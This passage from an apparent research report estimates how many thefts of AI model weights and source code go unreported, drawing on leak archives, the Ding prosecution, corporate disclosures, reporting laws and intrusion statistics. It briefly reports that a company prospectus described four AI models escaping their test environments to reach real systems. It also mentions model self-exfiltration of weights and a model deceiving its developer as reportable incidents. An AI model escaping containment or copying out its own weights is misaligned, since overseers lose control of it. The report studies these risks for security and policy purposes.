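Archives of takedown notices are even more one-sided. GitHub posts every valid copyright notice it receives, with personal details removed. Hugging Face keeps a smaller public collection, *takedown-notices*, which includes one from NovelAI dated 22 November 2022, eight days before the notice on GitHub. An owner can ask for the removal only of something that is already online, so every leak in these archives is a public release, and q is zero. The archives also miss public releases when the owner doesn't object. For example, Mensch seems to have commented on the Miqu page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the file was still up when VentureBeat wrote about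 it.

Extortion groups' websites have a different gap, because a company that pays quickly may never be listed. Its code then stays private, at least for a while, and the case is not counted. The sites also list invented victims, as 0APT's did. Press searches have the gaps of all these sources, because journalists work from company statements, court papers and whatever thieves post. A search for "leaked source code" is also more likely to find cases that somebody described as a leak.

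### What the lists are good for

The lists are much better evidence of how public releases happen than of how common they are. Hidden private thefts don't distort a description of the public ones, so a researcher who asks only about the seven public cases in the table can ignore q.

Those cases suggest that a model's owner faces other risks besides break-ins. Only one of the four sets of weights, NovelAI's, leaked through an intrusion. The other three leaked after they had gone to researchers or a customer, so a company that studied only hacking would miss the most common route in this small sample. None of the four leaks involved a known ransom demand, whereas Symantec and Nvidia both faced extortion.

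The lists also show how quickly leaked files become public. The Nvidia, NovelAI and LLaMA files were public within days of the theft or, in LLaMA's case, of the first authorised downloads. Removing them afterwards didn't work well. Anlatan was still tracking down copies almost eight weeks after the break-in, and Anthropic's notices didn't stop Claude Code from spreading. This supports treating public release as permanent, and it means an owner has very little time to act between a leak and its spread.

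The lists probably exaggerate how fast and how widely a typical leaked file spreads, because a popular model on 4chan is easier to notice than an obscure file on a server that few people visit. They also include few slow releases like Symantec's, partly because of censoring.

The four sets of weights are also old and fairly small. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model would take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A terabyte-scale model of the kind RAND assumed would take longer to download, and fewer people could run it, though a quantised copy like Miqu would be quicker to download and easier to run.

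Even a well-documented public leak is little evidence of how many private copies of the same model exist, because it takes only one person to post a file. If Meta had approved 1,000 researchers (an invented number), the LLaMA leak would be equally consistent with only one of them breaking the rules and with dozens having already passed the weights to an employer or a government. The senators' question about the number of approved researchers was a sensible place to start, but the answer would give only the number of people who could have leaked the model.

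## What indictments and lawsuits reveal

Two of the eight private thefts listed so far, at Goldman Sachs and at Google, became known through prosecutions. Court records are often the most detailed evidence on thefts that never lead to a public release, because prosecutors have to say who copied what and when, and the defendant can dispute their account. But several things have to happen before anyone is charged with a theft, and careful thieves are less likely to be charged than careless ones.

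### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files covered Google's AI chips, the systems that link thousands of them together and the software that assigns work to them. The charged trade secrets concerned the equipment for training and running large models, not model weights.

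Within weeks of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

Google discovered the main theft only after catching a smaller one. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history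 and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, about 19 months after they began. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google's systems logged employees' file transfers, so the evidence existed long before anyone looked at it. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment how Google heard about the conference. If Ding had not made the December uploads or appeared on stage in Beijing, he might well have left the company with more than 1,000 files without anyone noticing.

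Prosecutors made the case public on 6 March 2024, when they announced Ding's arrest in Newark, California, as reported in Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) charged him with four counts of trade secret theft and alleged that he took more than 500 files. Eleven months later, the superseding indictment doubled the number of files and charged seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft of trade secrets by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding of all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

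On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* contrasts with a standard range of zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

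Anyone compiling cases from official announcements could easily miss the reversal. The Justice Department published *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* the day after the verdict, and the announcement describes a theft to benefit China.

### What the record shows about use by others

The trial evidence showed that Ding copied the files, kept them and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023. It also showed that he had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

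Such statements are evidence of a plan, but they don't show that anyone carried it out. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said in his closing argument that his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). To prove the theft counts, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended to benefit someone other than Google, but not that anyone had built anything with the files. In June Chhabria wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

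Prosecutors could not link the thefts to the Chinese state because the timing did not fit. Ding copied the files behind the theft counts between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to work with state bodies dated from the following autumn. At a hearing reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never connected the two. His August order, excerpted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), added that no trial evidence indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, he had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

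An acquittal for lack of evidence leaves open whether any Chinese agency saw the files, and so do the sanctions that the State Department imposed on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies in October 2026. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of trade secrets, but the department didn't have to prove this to a jury. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that was also sanctioned, denied funding Zhisuan.

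The uncertainty about use doesn't affect the release ratio, but it matters a great deal for counting thefts by states. Charges of economic espionage are a poor measure of those thefts. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, so a conviction needn't involve a spy. The Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* reports that another jury convicted Ji Wang of economic espionage for stealing defence research that he hoped to use to start a business in China.

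### From a theft to a public charge

Prosecutors usually depend on the victim to notice a theft and report it. Indictments therefore mostly omit thefts that the owner misses or prefers to handle quietly, for example by dismissing an employee who agrees to delete the files. Investigators sometimes discover a theft before the victim does, for instance when they are already watching a group of hackers and find the victim's files on the group's servers.

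Indictments and lawsuits also require a suspect. Ding worked under his own name on a laptop issued by Google. If an outsider uses stolen passwords and rented servers, the company may know that its code was stolen but not who took it. The lack of a suspect therefore keeps thefts by careful outsiders out of court records far more often than thefts by employees.

Prosecutors also need evidence they can use in open court. An intelligence service may know about a theft because it has an informant in the organisation that received the files or has broken into its network. Using that evidence at trial could expose the source. American judges can let prosecutors substitute summaries for classified documents, but if a fair trial requires the original, the government may have to choose between dropping the case and risking the source. A theft that officials know about only through spying can therefore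 remain hidden for as long as the source is worth protecting. Thefts by foreign states are especially likely to be known only in this way.

Finally, prosecutors have to decide to bring the charge and make it public. They can keep an indictment sealed in the hope that the suspect will travel to a country that would arrest him. They may also doubt that a case against a foreign organisation is worth the effort. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how companies in China's state-owned Pangang group spent years disputing whether American prosecutors had delivered the summonses properly. The district court repeatedly sided with the companies. The rules changed in 2016, partly because of this dispute, but the Justice Department eventually dropped the case for good.

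These steps multiply, just as the steps in q did. Suppose that departing employees and foreign intelligence services each commit 100 thefts, with these invented chances of clearing each step:

| Step | Employees | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices and reports the theft | 50% | 20% |
| Investigators identify a suspect | 90% | 30% |
| The evidence is usable in open court | 80% | 30% |
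| Prosecutors bring and unseal a charge | 30% | 30% |
| Expected public charges per 100 thefts | 10.8 | 0.5 |

Court records would then contain about 20 thefts by employees for every theft by an intelligence service, even though the two groups had stolen equally often and prosecutors were equally willing to charge them.

### Insiders within reach and hackers abroad

Real cases show a similar divide in how long charges take to become public. The table gives the time from the first known or alleged copying or intrusion to the public charge.

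| Accused | Position | First act | Charge made public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Aleynikov | Goldman Sachs employee | June 2009 | July 2009 | About 1 month |
| Linwei Ding | Google employee | May 2022 | March 2024 | About 21 months |
| Samaneh Ghandali and two others | Employees of Google and other technology firms | By August 2023 | February 2026 | At least 30 months |
| Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi | Hackers in China | 2009 | July 2020 | Nearly 11 years |
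| Yin Kecheng | Hacker in China | 2013 | March 2025 | 11 to 12 years |

The Ghandali charges are still allegations. According to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*, prosecutors say Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and she then signed an affidavit denying she had shared anything outside the company. Ding had signed a false statement when Google confronted him. Prosecutors say Ghandali and her husband then photographed hundreds of computer screens. A photograph of a screen leaves no file transfer for a company to log, so an employee who had worked this way from the start would have been much harder to catch.

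The case against Li and Dong is the closest match to a theft of source code by hackers with state links. American prosecutors accused them of stealing source code and other technical data from companies in several countries, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the pair demanded payment from at least one victim and threatened to publish its source code. Whether such a theft stayed private or became a public leak could therefore depend on whether the victim paid.

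Yin's case concerned stolen data more generally. RTTNews' *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025) reports that the FBI began investigating APT27, the hacking group linked to him, in 2014, but the charges for his acts from 2013 to 2015 became public only in March 2025. Bruce's *Sanctions On China-Based Hacker And Data Broker* (2025) reports that on the same day the Justice Department unsealed charges against eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The United States also offered rewards of up to $2 million each for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Yin and an alleged accomplice, Zhou Shuai.

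The lags for hackers partly reflect how long they kept hacking. Prosecutors said Li and Dong were still active in 2020, so the lag from their last alleged act was short, but for Yin's 2013–2015 charges the lag was at least nine years. The table also leaves out indictments that are still sealed and thefts that prosecutors will charge later, which makes typical lags look shorter than they are. If a Chinese hacker copied an AI company's weights in 2024 and the case took as long as Yin's, the charge would appear around 2035.

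Charges against people who cannot be arrested also go untested in court. Ding's lawyers spent two years attacking the prosecution's case, and the judge eventually described a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). Nobody is likely to cross-examine the witnesses against Yin. The indictments that allege the closest ties to a foreign state are therefore often the ones that no court will check, so they should be treated as serious official claims rather than findings.

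The government can use sanctions to publicise a theft without arresting anyone. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thieves or their customers are overseas. In February 2026 the United States used a new sanctions law on trade secret theft for the first time, against a Russian broker that had dealt in stolen American cyber tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*. If none of the software has since become public, adding this theft to the 15 known cases would lower the observed release ratio from 47% to 44%.

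### Lawsuits between AI companies

A company that suspects a former employee of taking its secrets can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot in July, when he was planning to join OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. OpenAI denied this. That month Scale AI, which supplies training data, also sued a former employee and his new employer, Mercor.

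These suits became public within weeks or months of the alleged copying, much sooner than most of the criminal cases. They are also weaker evidence, because a complaint is one side's account and a company losing staff to a competitor has reasons to sue besides recovering its files. Many suits settle without any finding on what happened. Even if the plaintiff proves that an engineer copied files, it must separately show that the new employer received or used them. A cautious researcher would record such a case as an alleged theft until there is a judgment or an admission, and would record use by the rival only if there is separate evidence of it.

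Civil suits are an even more selective sample of thefts than prosecutions are, because the plaintiff needs a named defendant whom a court can reach. Plaintiffs often find one when an employee moves to a nearby competitor. Lawsuits can therefore provide some evidence about how engineers carry secrets around Silicon Valley, but almost none about foreign intelligence services.

### What counts of prosecutions measure

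The number of prosecutions depends on the number of thefts and on where prosecutors look. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related crimes linked to China. Critics argued that it produced weak cases and shifted its focus from stolen secrets to academics who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions.

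Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of deceiving NASA about his links to a Chinese university, not of stealing technology. After a jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding no evidence that he had intended to defraud the agency. Hu's lawyer said that the FBI, under a directive to find Chinese economic espionage, had "concocted a crime where one did not exist", according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

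The government accepted part of the criticism. When Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the programme, he said his review had found no sign of bias in its decisions, but he conceded that grouping the cases under one label had fed a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also maintained that the threat from the Chinese government was real and that prosecutions would continue, which they did. In April 2025, Chhabria said of Ding's case that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if another country had been involved (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). Yet a jury convicted Ding of theft and Chhabria upheld those convictions, so a case can reflect enforcement priorities and still concern a real theft.

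Prosecutors' priorities can distort counts in the same way as unequal visibility. Suppose 100 thefts benefit Chinese firms and 100 benefit firms elsewhere, and prosecutors charge 20% of the Chinese cases but 5% of the others. China would then account for 20 of the 25 prosecutions, or 80%, although its firms benefited from only half of the thefts. But even an 80% share of prosecutions could understate China's share of the thefts if thieves working for China were much better at avoiding detection.

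When there are very few convictions, one ruling can erase the whole count without changing the number of files that were copied. In January 2026 an FBI official called Ding's case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. By the end of August his seven espionage convictions had been thrown out, though the Justice Department's appeal could restore them.

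## What companies disclose and what the law requires

Five of the eight private thefts in the list of known cases became public only because the company announced them. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI chose not to announce the breach. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

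OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023, and they also told the board. They didn't tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The executives' reasoning about customers is fairly consistent with the law. Most breach notification laws, such as US state laws and the EU's data protection regulation, protect people whose personal data has been exposed. Notes on how to build a language model are usually not personal data, however valuable they are. The reasoning about the hacker is weaker because it depended on OpenAI's own attribution. The FBI might have been able to check that attribution, but the executives relied on it when they decided not to call the FBI.

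This report doesn't count the forum breach as a theft of code or weights, since nobody has shown that the hacker copied either. The breach is still useful evidence about disclosure, because OpenAI's staff knew about it for about 15 months before the public did. A theft known only to a few executives and a security team could probably stay secret for much longer.

### Companies that announced a theft

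On 12 January 2010, Google announced that in mid-December it had detected an attack from China that resulted in "the theft of intellectual property". It did not say what the property was, or whether anyone had used or published it. In April the New York Times, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the investigation, reported that the stolen property included Gaia, the software that controlled password access to Google's services. No public copy of Gaia is known.

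Google also said the attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Adobe acknowledged an attack the same day, but most of the others have never identified themselves. Google had an unusual reason to disclose the attack, because it used the same announcement to say it would stop censoring its search results in China.

Microsoft's disclosures in 2024 changed as its investigation went on. In January the company said a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into senior staff's email accounts, and that it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code. On 8 March it said the group had since used information from those emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories. Microsoft reported access but not copying, so on that statement alone the incident counts as a breach, not a theft.

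That label could be wrong. After an earlier intrusion, Microsoft said on 31 December 2020 that the intruders had viewed some of its source code. Seven weeks later, it said they had also downloaded parts of the code for Azure, Intune and Exchange, so that case is on the list.

F5 makes equipment that manages traffic on company and government networks. In October 2025 it gave a more specific account of a breach than Google or Microsoft had. It said a state-backed intruder had copied parts of the source code of its main product, BIG-IP, and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. It knew of no attacks using those flaws, it said, and had found no sign that the intruder had altered its software. Investigators have linked the intruder to a wider espionage campaign.

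A company's statement about whether stolen files have been used is only as reliable as its ability to observe the thief. F5 could watch for attacks on its customers, where a thief might exploit the flaws, but it had no comparable way of knowing whether engineers abroad were studying the code. A report of no evidence of use may rule out some easily detected kinds of use, but it is little evidence against a rival or an intelligence service reading the files in private.

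### The Fireworks breaches

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and customises AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. The company discovered the first on 6 October and attributed it to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. The group took account and billing information and "secrets", meaning passwords and keys that give access to a system. On 24 October intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and gained access to internal data, billing records, datasets and what Greig describes only as "other AI-related data".

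That last phrase could cover almost anything. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, is more specific and mentions "partially created" AI models, presumably ones that customers were still training or adapting. But UNN places the models and datasets in the first breach, while Greig mentions datasets only in connection with the second.

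The reports describe access to those models, not copying, so the case doesn't belong on the list yet. If the intruders did copy them, this would be the first known theft of weights without a known public release. The observed ratio for weights would fall from 4 out of 4 to 4 out of 5, or 80%. More importantly, the formula would have a private case to scale up, and with p at 0.95 and q at 0.1 it would give a release ratio of about 30%. Many of Fireworks' customers adapt models whose original weights are already public, so only their changes would be secret.

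Fireworks said it had notified the affected customers. One of them, the software company Notion, learned of the incident on 2 November and heard four days later that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion then published its own notice. When a customer's model is stolen from a hosting company, either company might therefore disclose the theft, but the customer can only do so if the host tells it enough.

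Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and leave the company with the bill. Greig quotes investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Victims will eventually notice a bill like that, but copying a model's weights produces no such bill, so counts of attacks on AI companies probably overstate the share of criminals who steal computing time.

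### One theft under different laws

Whether a company must report a theft of weights depends largely on which law applies. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a company's best model, and the company finds the evidence in its logs two months later. The intruder took no personal data, the weights haven't appeared online, and nobody knows of any harm.

**US securities rules.** A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents in a public filing. The rule defines an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them. Copying a model's weights without authorization meets this definition because it breaches their confidentiality.

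The harder question is whether the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important. A company that lost the weights of a flagship model could argue that the effect on its finances was small. Anthropic, for example, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4 would be about 0.007% of that. The argument might well fail, because newer models cost more and the SEC also expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitive position. Still, the company makes the initial judgement, and if it decides that the theft isn't material, the public may never learn about it.

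A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing for up to 30 days by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the postponement by up to 30 days, and in extraordinary circumstances by up to another 60 for national security. Any further delay requires an order from the SEC.

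F5 used this exception. It learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025, the Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September, and F5 filed its disclosure on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery. The exception is most likely to apply to thefts by foreign states, so a researcher who counts recent cases will miss some of these thefts for a few months.

The rule doesn't cover companies outside the SEC's reporting system. It didn't apply to the OpenAI forum breach, both because OpenAI was privately held and because the rule did not yet exist. Anthropic's share sale brought it within the system. A company can therefore become subject to the rule without any change in how often thieves attack it.

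California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

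The silent copying fits none of these, so the company would not have to report it. Even if someone were later injured, the company would need to connect the injury to the stolen copy, which could be very difficult if the thief ran the model on private computers. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised and aggregated information.

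The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. Its definition of a safety incident included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A company could have disputed whether a silent theft met that test, but a hostile state obtaining a copy would probably have met it.

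Amendments have brought the law's definitions close to California's. Under California's wording, the silent copying is not reportable because it has caused no death or injury. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

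The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Taken alone, that definition probably excludes silent copying of a model.

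The code of practice that accompanies the Act, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further. Its section on incidents lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, with an initial report due within five days. The phrase covers both a model that copies out its own weights and a thief who copies them. A signatory would therefore probably have to report a theft, though its lawyers could argue that a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The AI Office must keep the information confidential, so a report wouldn't normally reach the public.

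| Rules | Must the company report the silent copying? | Who receives the report? | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Yes, if the company is listed and the theft is material | SEC, in a public filing | Yes, possibly after a delay |
| SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No, on California's wording | Department of Financial Services | No |
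| EU AI Act alone | Probably not | AI Office | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if the company has signed | AI Office | No |

Laws that require reports only after proven harm could make observation bias worse, because they are more likely to capture public releases, which are already easier to see. If a thief posts a model online, many people can misuse it, and investigators may be able to trace an injury to the leak. But if an intelligence service keeps the model to itself, any harm is likely to be secret too.

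### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The threats it named to its data and models included foreign states, employees with access to its systems, and people who might take a job there under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing sensitive information.

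In the prospectus, Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model. The delay lasted more than a month and was meant to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report carried by NDTV.

A delay that long sets back a company racing its competitors, so it suggests that Anthropic took the threat seriously, but it isn't evidence of a theft. The reported explanation is consistent with Anthropic having discovered an attempted intrusion, received a critical security review, or decided that a more capable model needed better protection than the last one.

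Warnings about theft are even weaker evidence. American companies must list the main risks to their business when they sell shares, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. A company is about as likely to warn of theft if its weights have never been stolen as if they were stolen without its noticing, so the warning should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a theft occurred. An incident report, by contrast, describes a particular event, ideally with a date, the files involved and what the intruder did with them.

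A prospectus can contain incident reports as well as warnings. Anthropic's prospectus described tests in which four of its models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Press accounts of the filing mention no comparable incident involving stolen weights.

This silence is somewhat informative, because American law punishes companies for misleading investors about risks that have already come true. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four companies over their statements about the SolarWinds hack, a Russian espionage campaign that became public in 2020. The SEC found that Unisys had described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions, and that the email security company Mimecast had failed to disclose the nature of the code the hackers stole. The four companies paid penalties without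 admitting or denying the findings.

If Anthropic had known of a material theft of weights, leaving it out of the prospectus would have been a serious legal risk. The lack of any reported theft is therefore modest evidence that the company knew of none by late October 2026, but it isn't evidence about undetected thefts.

### Why companies stay silent

Companies' reluctance to report is hard to study because researchers can ask only about incidents that companies are willing to discuss. In *Corporate under-reporting of cybercrime*, a master's project at Royal Holloway, University of London, Lydon (2022) partly avoided this problem by interviewing 12 experienced security professionals anonymously. They said most companies do not report cybercrimes to the police. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate the percentage of companies that report, and telling the police is different from telling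 the public, but the interviewees had seen how companies make these decisions.

Lydon describes several kinds of barriers to reporting. Some companies can't report properly, while others fear the consequences or weigh the risks and decide against it. Ineffective law enforcement and the lack of any benefit to the company also discourage reporting. These last two barriers are particularly relevant to stolen weights. An owner whose model is posted online has a reason to act publicly, because it needs websites to remove the copies. But a court order is unlikely to recover a model from a foreign intelligence service, and announcing the theft would mainly worry customers and investors.

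Lydon also cites a World Bank working paper from 2004 that called the lack of incentives for "truthful disclosure" of security problems a market failure. The company bears the cost of disclosing, while much of the benefit goes to others who can use the information to protect themselves. In December 2020, for example, the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that this openness was the reason investigators could examine the SolarWinds attack at all.

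Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, used stock prices to compare attacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month of discovery, share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has occurred.

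Part of the 3.6% could be investors' reaction to the concealment, so the withheld attacks weren't necessarily five times as bad. The sample is also skewed because it includes only the withheld attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Attacks that stayed secret may have been milder, or the attackers may have been more careful.

If managers do disclose when they expect the news to come out anyway, their incentive to stay silent is strongest for private thefts. An owner who finds its code on a public website has little left to hide, while one who finds an old intrusion in its logs, with no sign of the stolen files anywhere, can reasonably hope that nobody will ever know. This incentive lowers q more than p, which directly affects the release ratio.

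Mandatory disclosure can counter this incentive, but it has drawbacks too. An early announcement may alert the intruder that the company has noticed the breach, or direct other attackers to an unfixed weakness. It may also be wrong. Lydon describes how the credit agency Equifax drew heavy criticism in 2017 both for waiting months to announce a breach and for repeatedly raising its estimate of the number of records involved. A company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to say as little as possible until the investigation is over.

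### The case for confidential reporting

Under confidential reporting, a developer would tell a designated government agency about any copying of its weights, whether or not anyone had been harmed, without the news reaching customers and investors. The agency could warn other developers about the method and check the company's view of who was responsible. In the OpenAI case, an agency could have checked the company's belief that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

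Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly. A 2022 American law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies provides for mandatory reports within 72 hours of a covered incident, with similar protections. It exempts the reports from public records requests and limits their use against the company that made them.

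An annual count of reported thefts, divided into those that had led to a public release and those that hadn't, would be the most useful figure for estimating the release ratio. The agency could publish it without naming any company, but there are so few frontier developers that even "one theft of model weights" would lead people to guess which one was affected, and they might suspect a company that had lost nothing. The agency could reduce this problem by reporting totals over several years, though the figures would be less timely.

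Confidential reporting can also harm customers and investors. A company that buys access to a model might want to know that a hostile state can study the same model for weaknesses, and investors might want to know that a competitor has a copy. A confidential system would leave both uninformed unless other laws required disclosure, so it works better alongside public reporting than in place of it. An agency that collected detailed accounts of how thieves had reached the weights of leading models would also become an attractive target itself.

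NASA warns that its voluntary aviation reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to submit them. A compulsory system would reduce this bias, provided companies expected to be caught if they stayed silent.

Even if companies complied fully, researchers would learn only of the thefts that companies had noticed and recognised. In the earlier example, q was 5%, so the 8 known private thefts implied about 160 in total. If companies had reported every theft they recognised, instead of a quarter of them, q would have risen to 20%, and researchers could have expected to know of 32 private thefts. With the same 12 known public releases, the observed ratio would have fallen from 60% to 27%, still nearly four times the true figure of 7%. The other 128 private thefts would have stayed hidden because the companies did not know that their code had been taken, even if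 some knew that somebody had been in the network.

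## How long intrusions go unnoticed

Security firms that investigate break-ins measure dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, which companies call in after a breach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers its 2025 investigations, gives a median dwell time of 14 days. That was up from 11 days in 2024 but down from 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

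The overall median combines kinds of intruder that go unnoticed for very different lengths of time. In 2025, the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at the victim company.

Mandiant also records how victims first learned of the intrusion. It gives figures for all cases and for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files or systems and demand payment. Ransomware made up about 13% of the investigations, which allows a rough calculation for the rest:

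| Who noticed or told the victim first | All cases | Ransomware | Other cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff | 52% | 41% | 54% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% | 37% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | 10% |

Ransomware shortens the median dwell time because the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. But it makes up only 13% of cases, so it can't explain most of the gap between 14 days and 122. If 13 of 100 intrusions were ransomware and victims noticed all 13 within two weeks, removing them would move the median from roughly the 50th-shortest dwell time of the original 100 to the 57th. Other extortionists also make themselves known.

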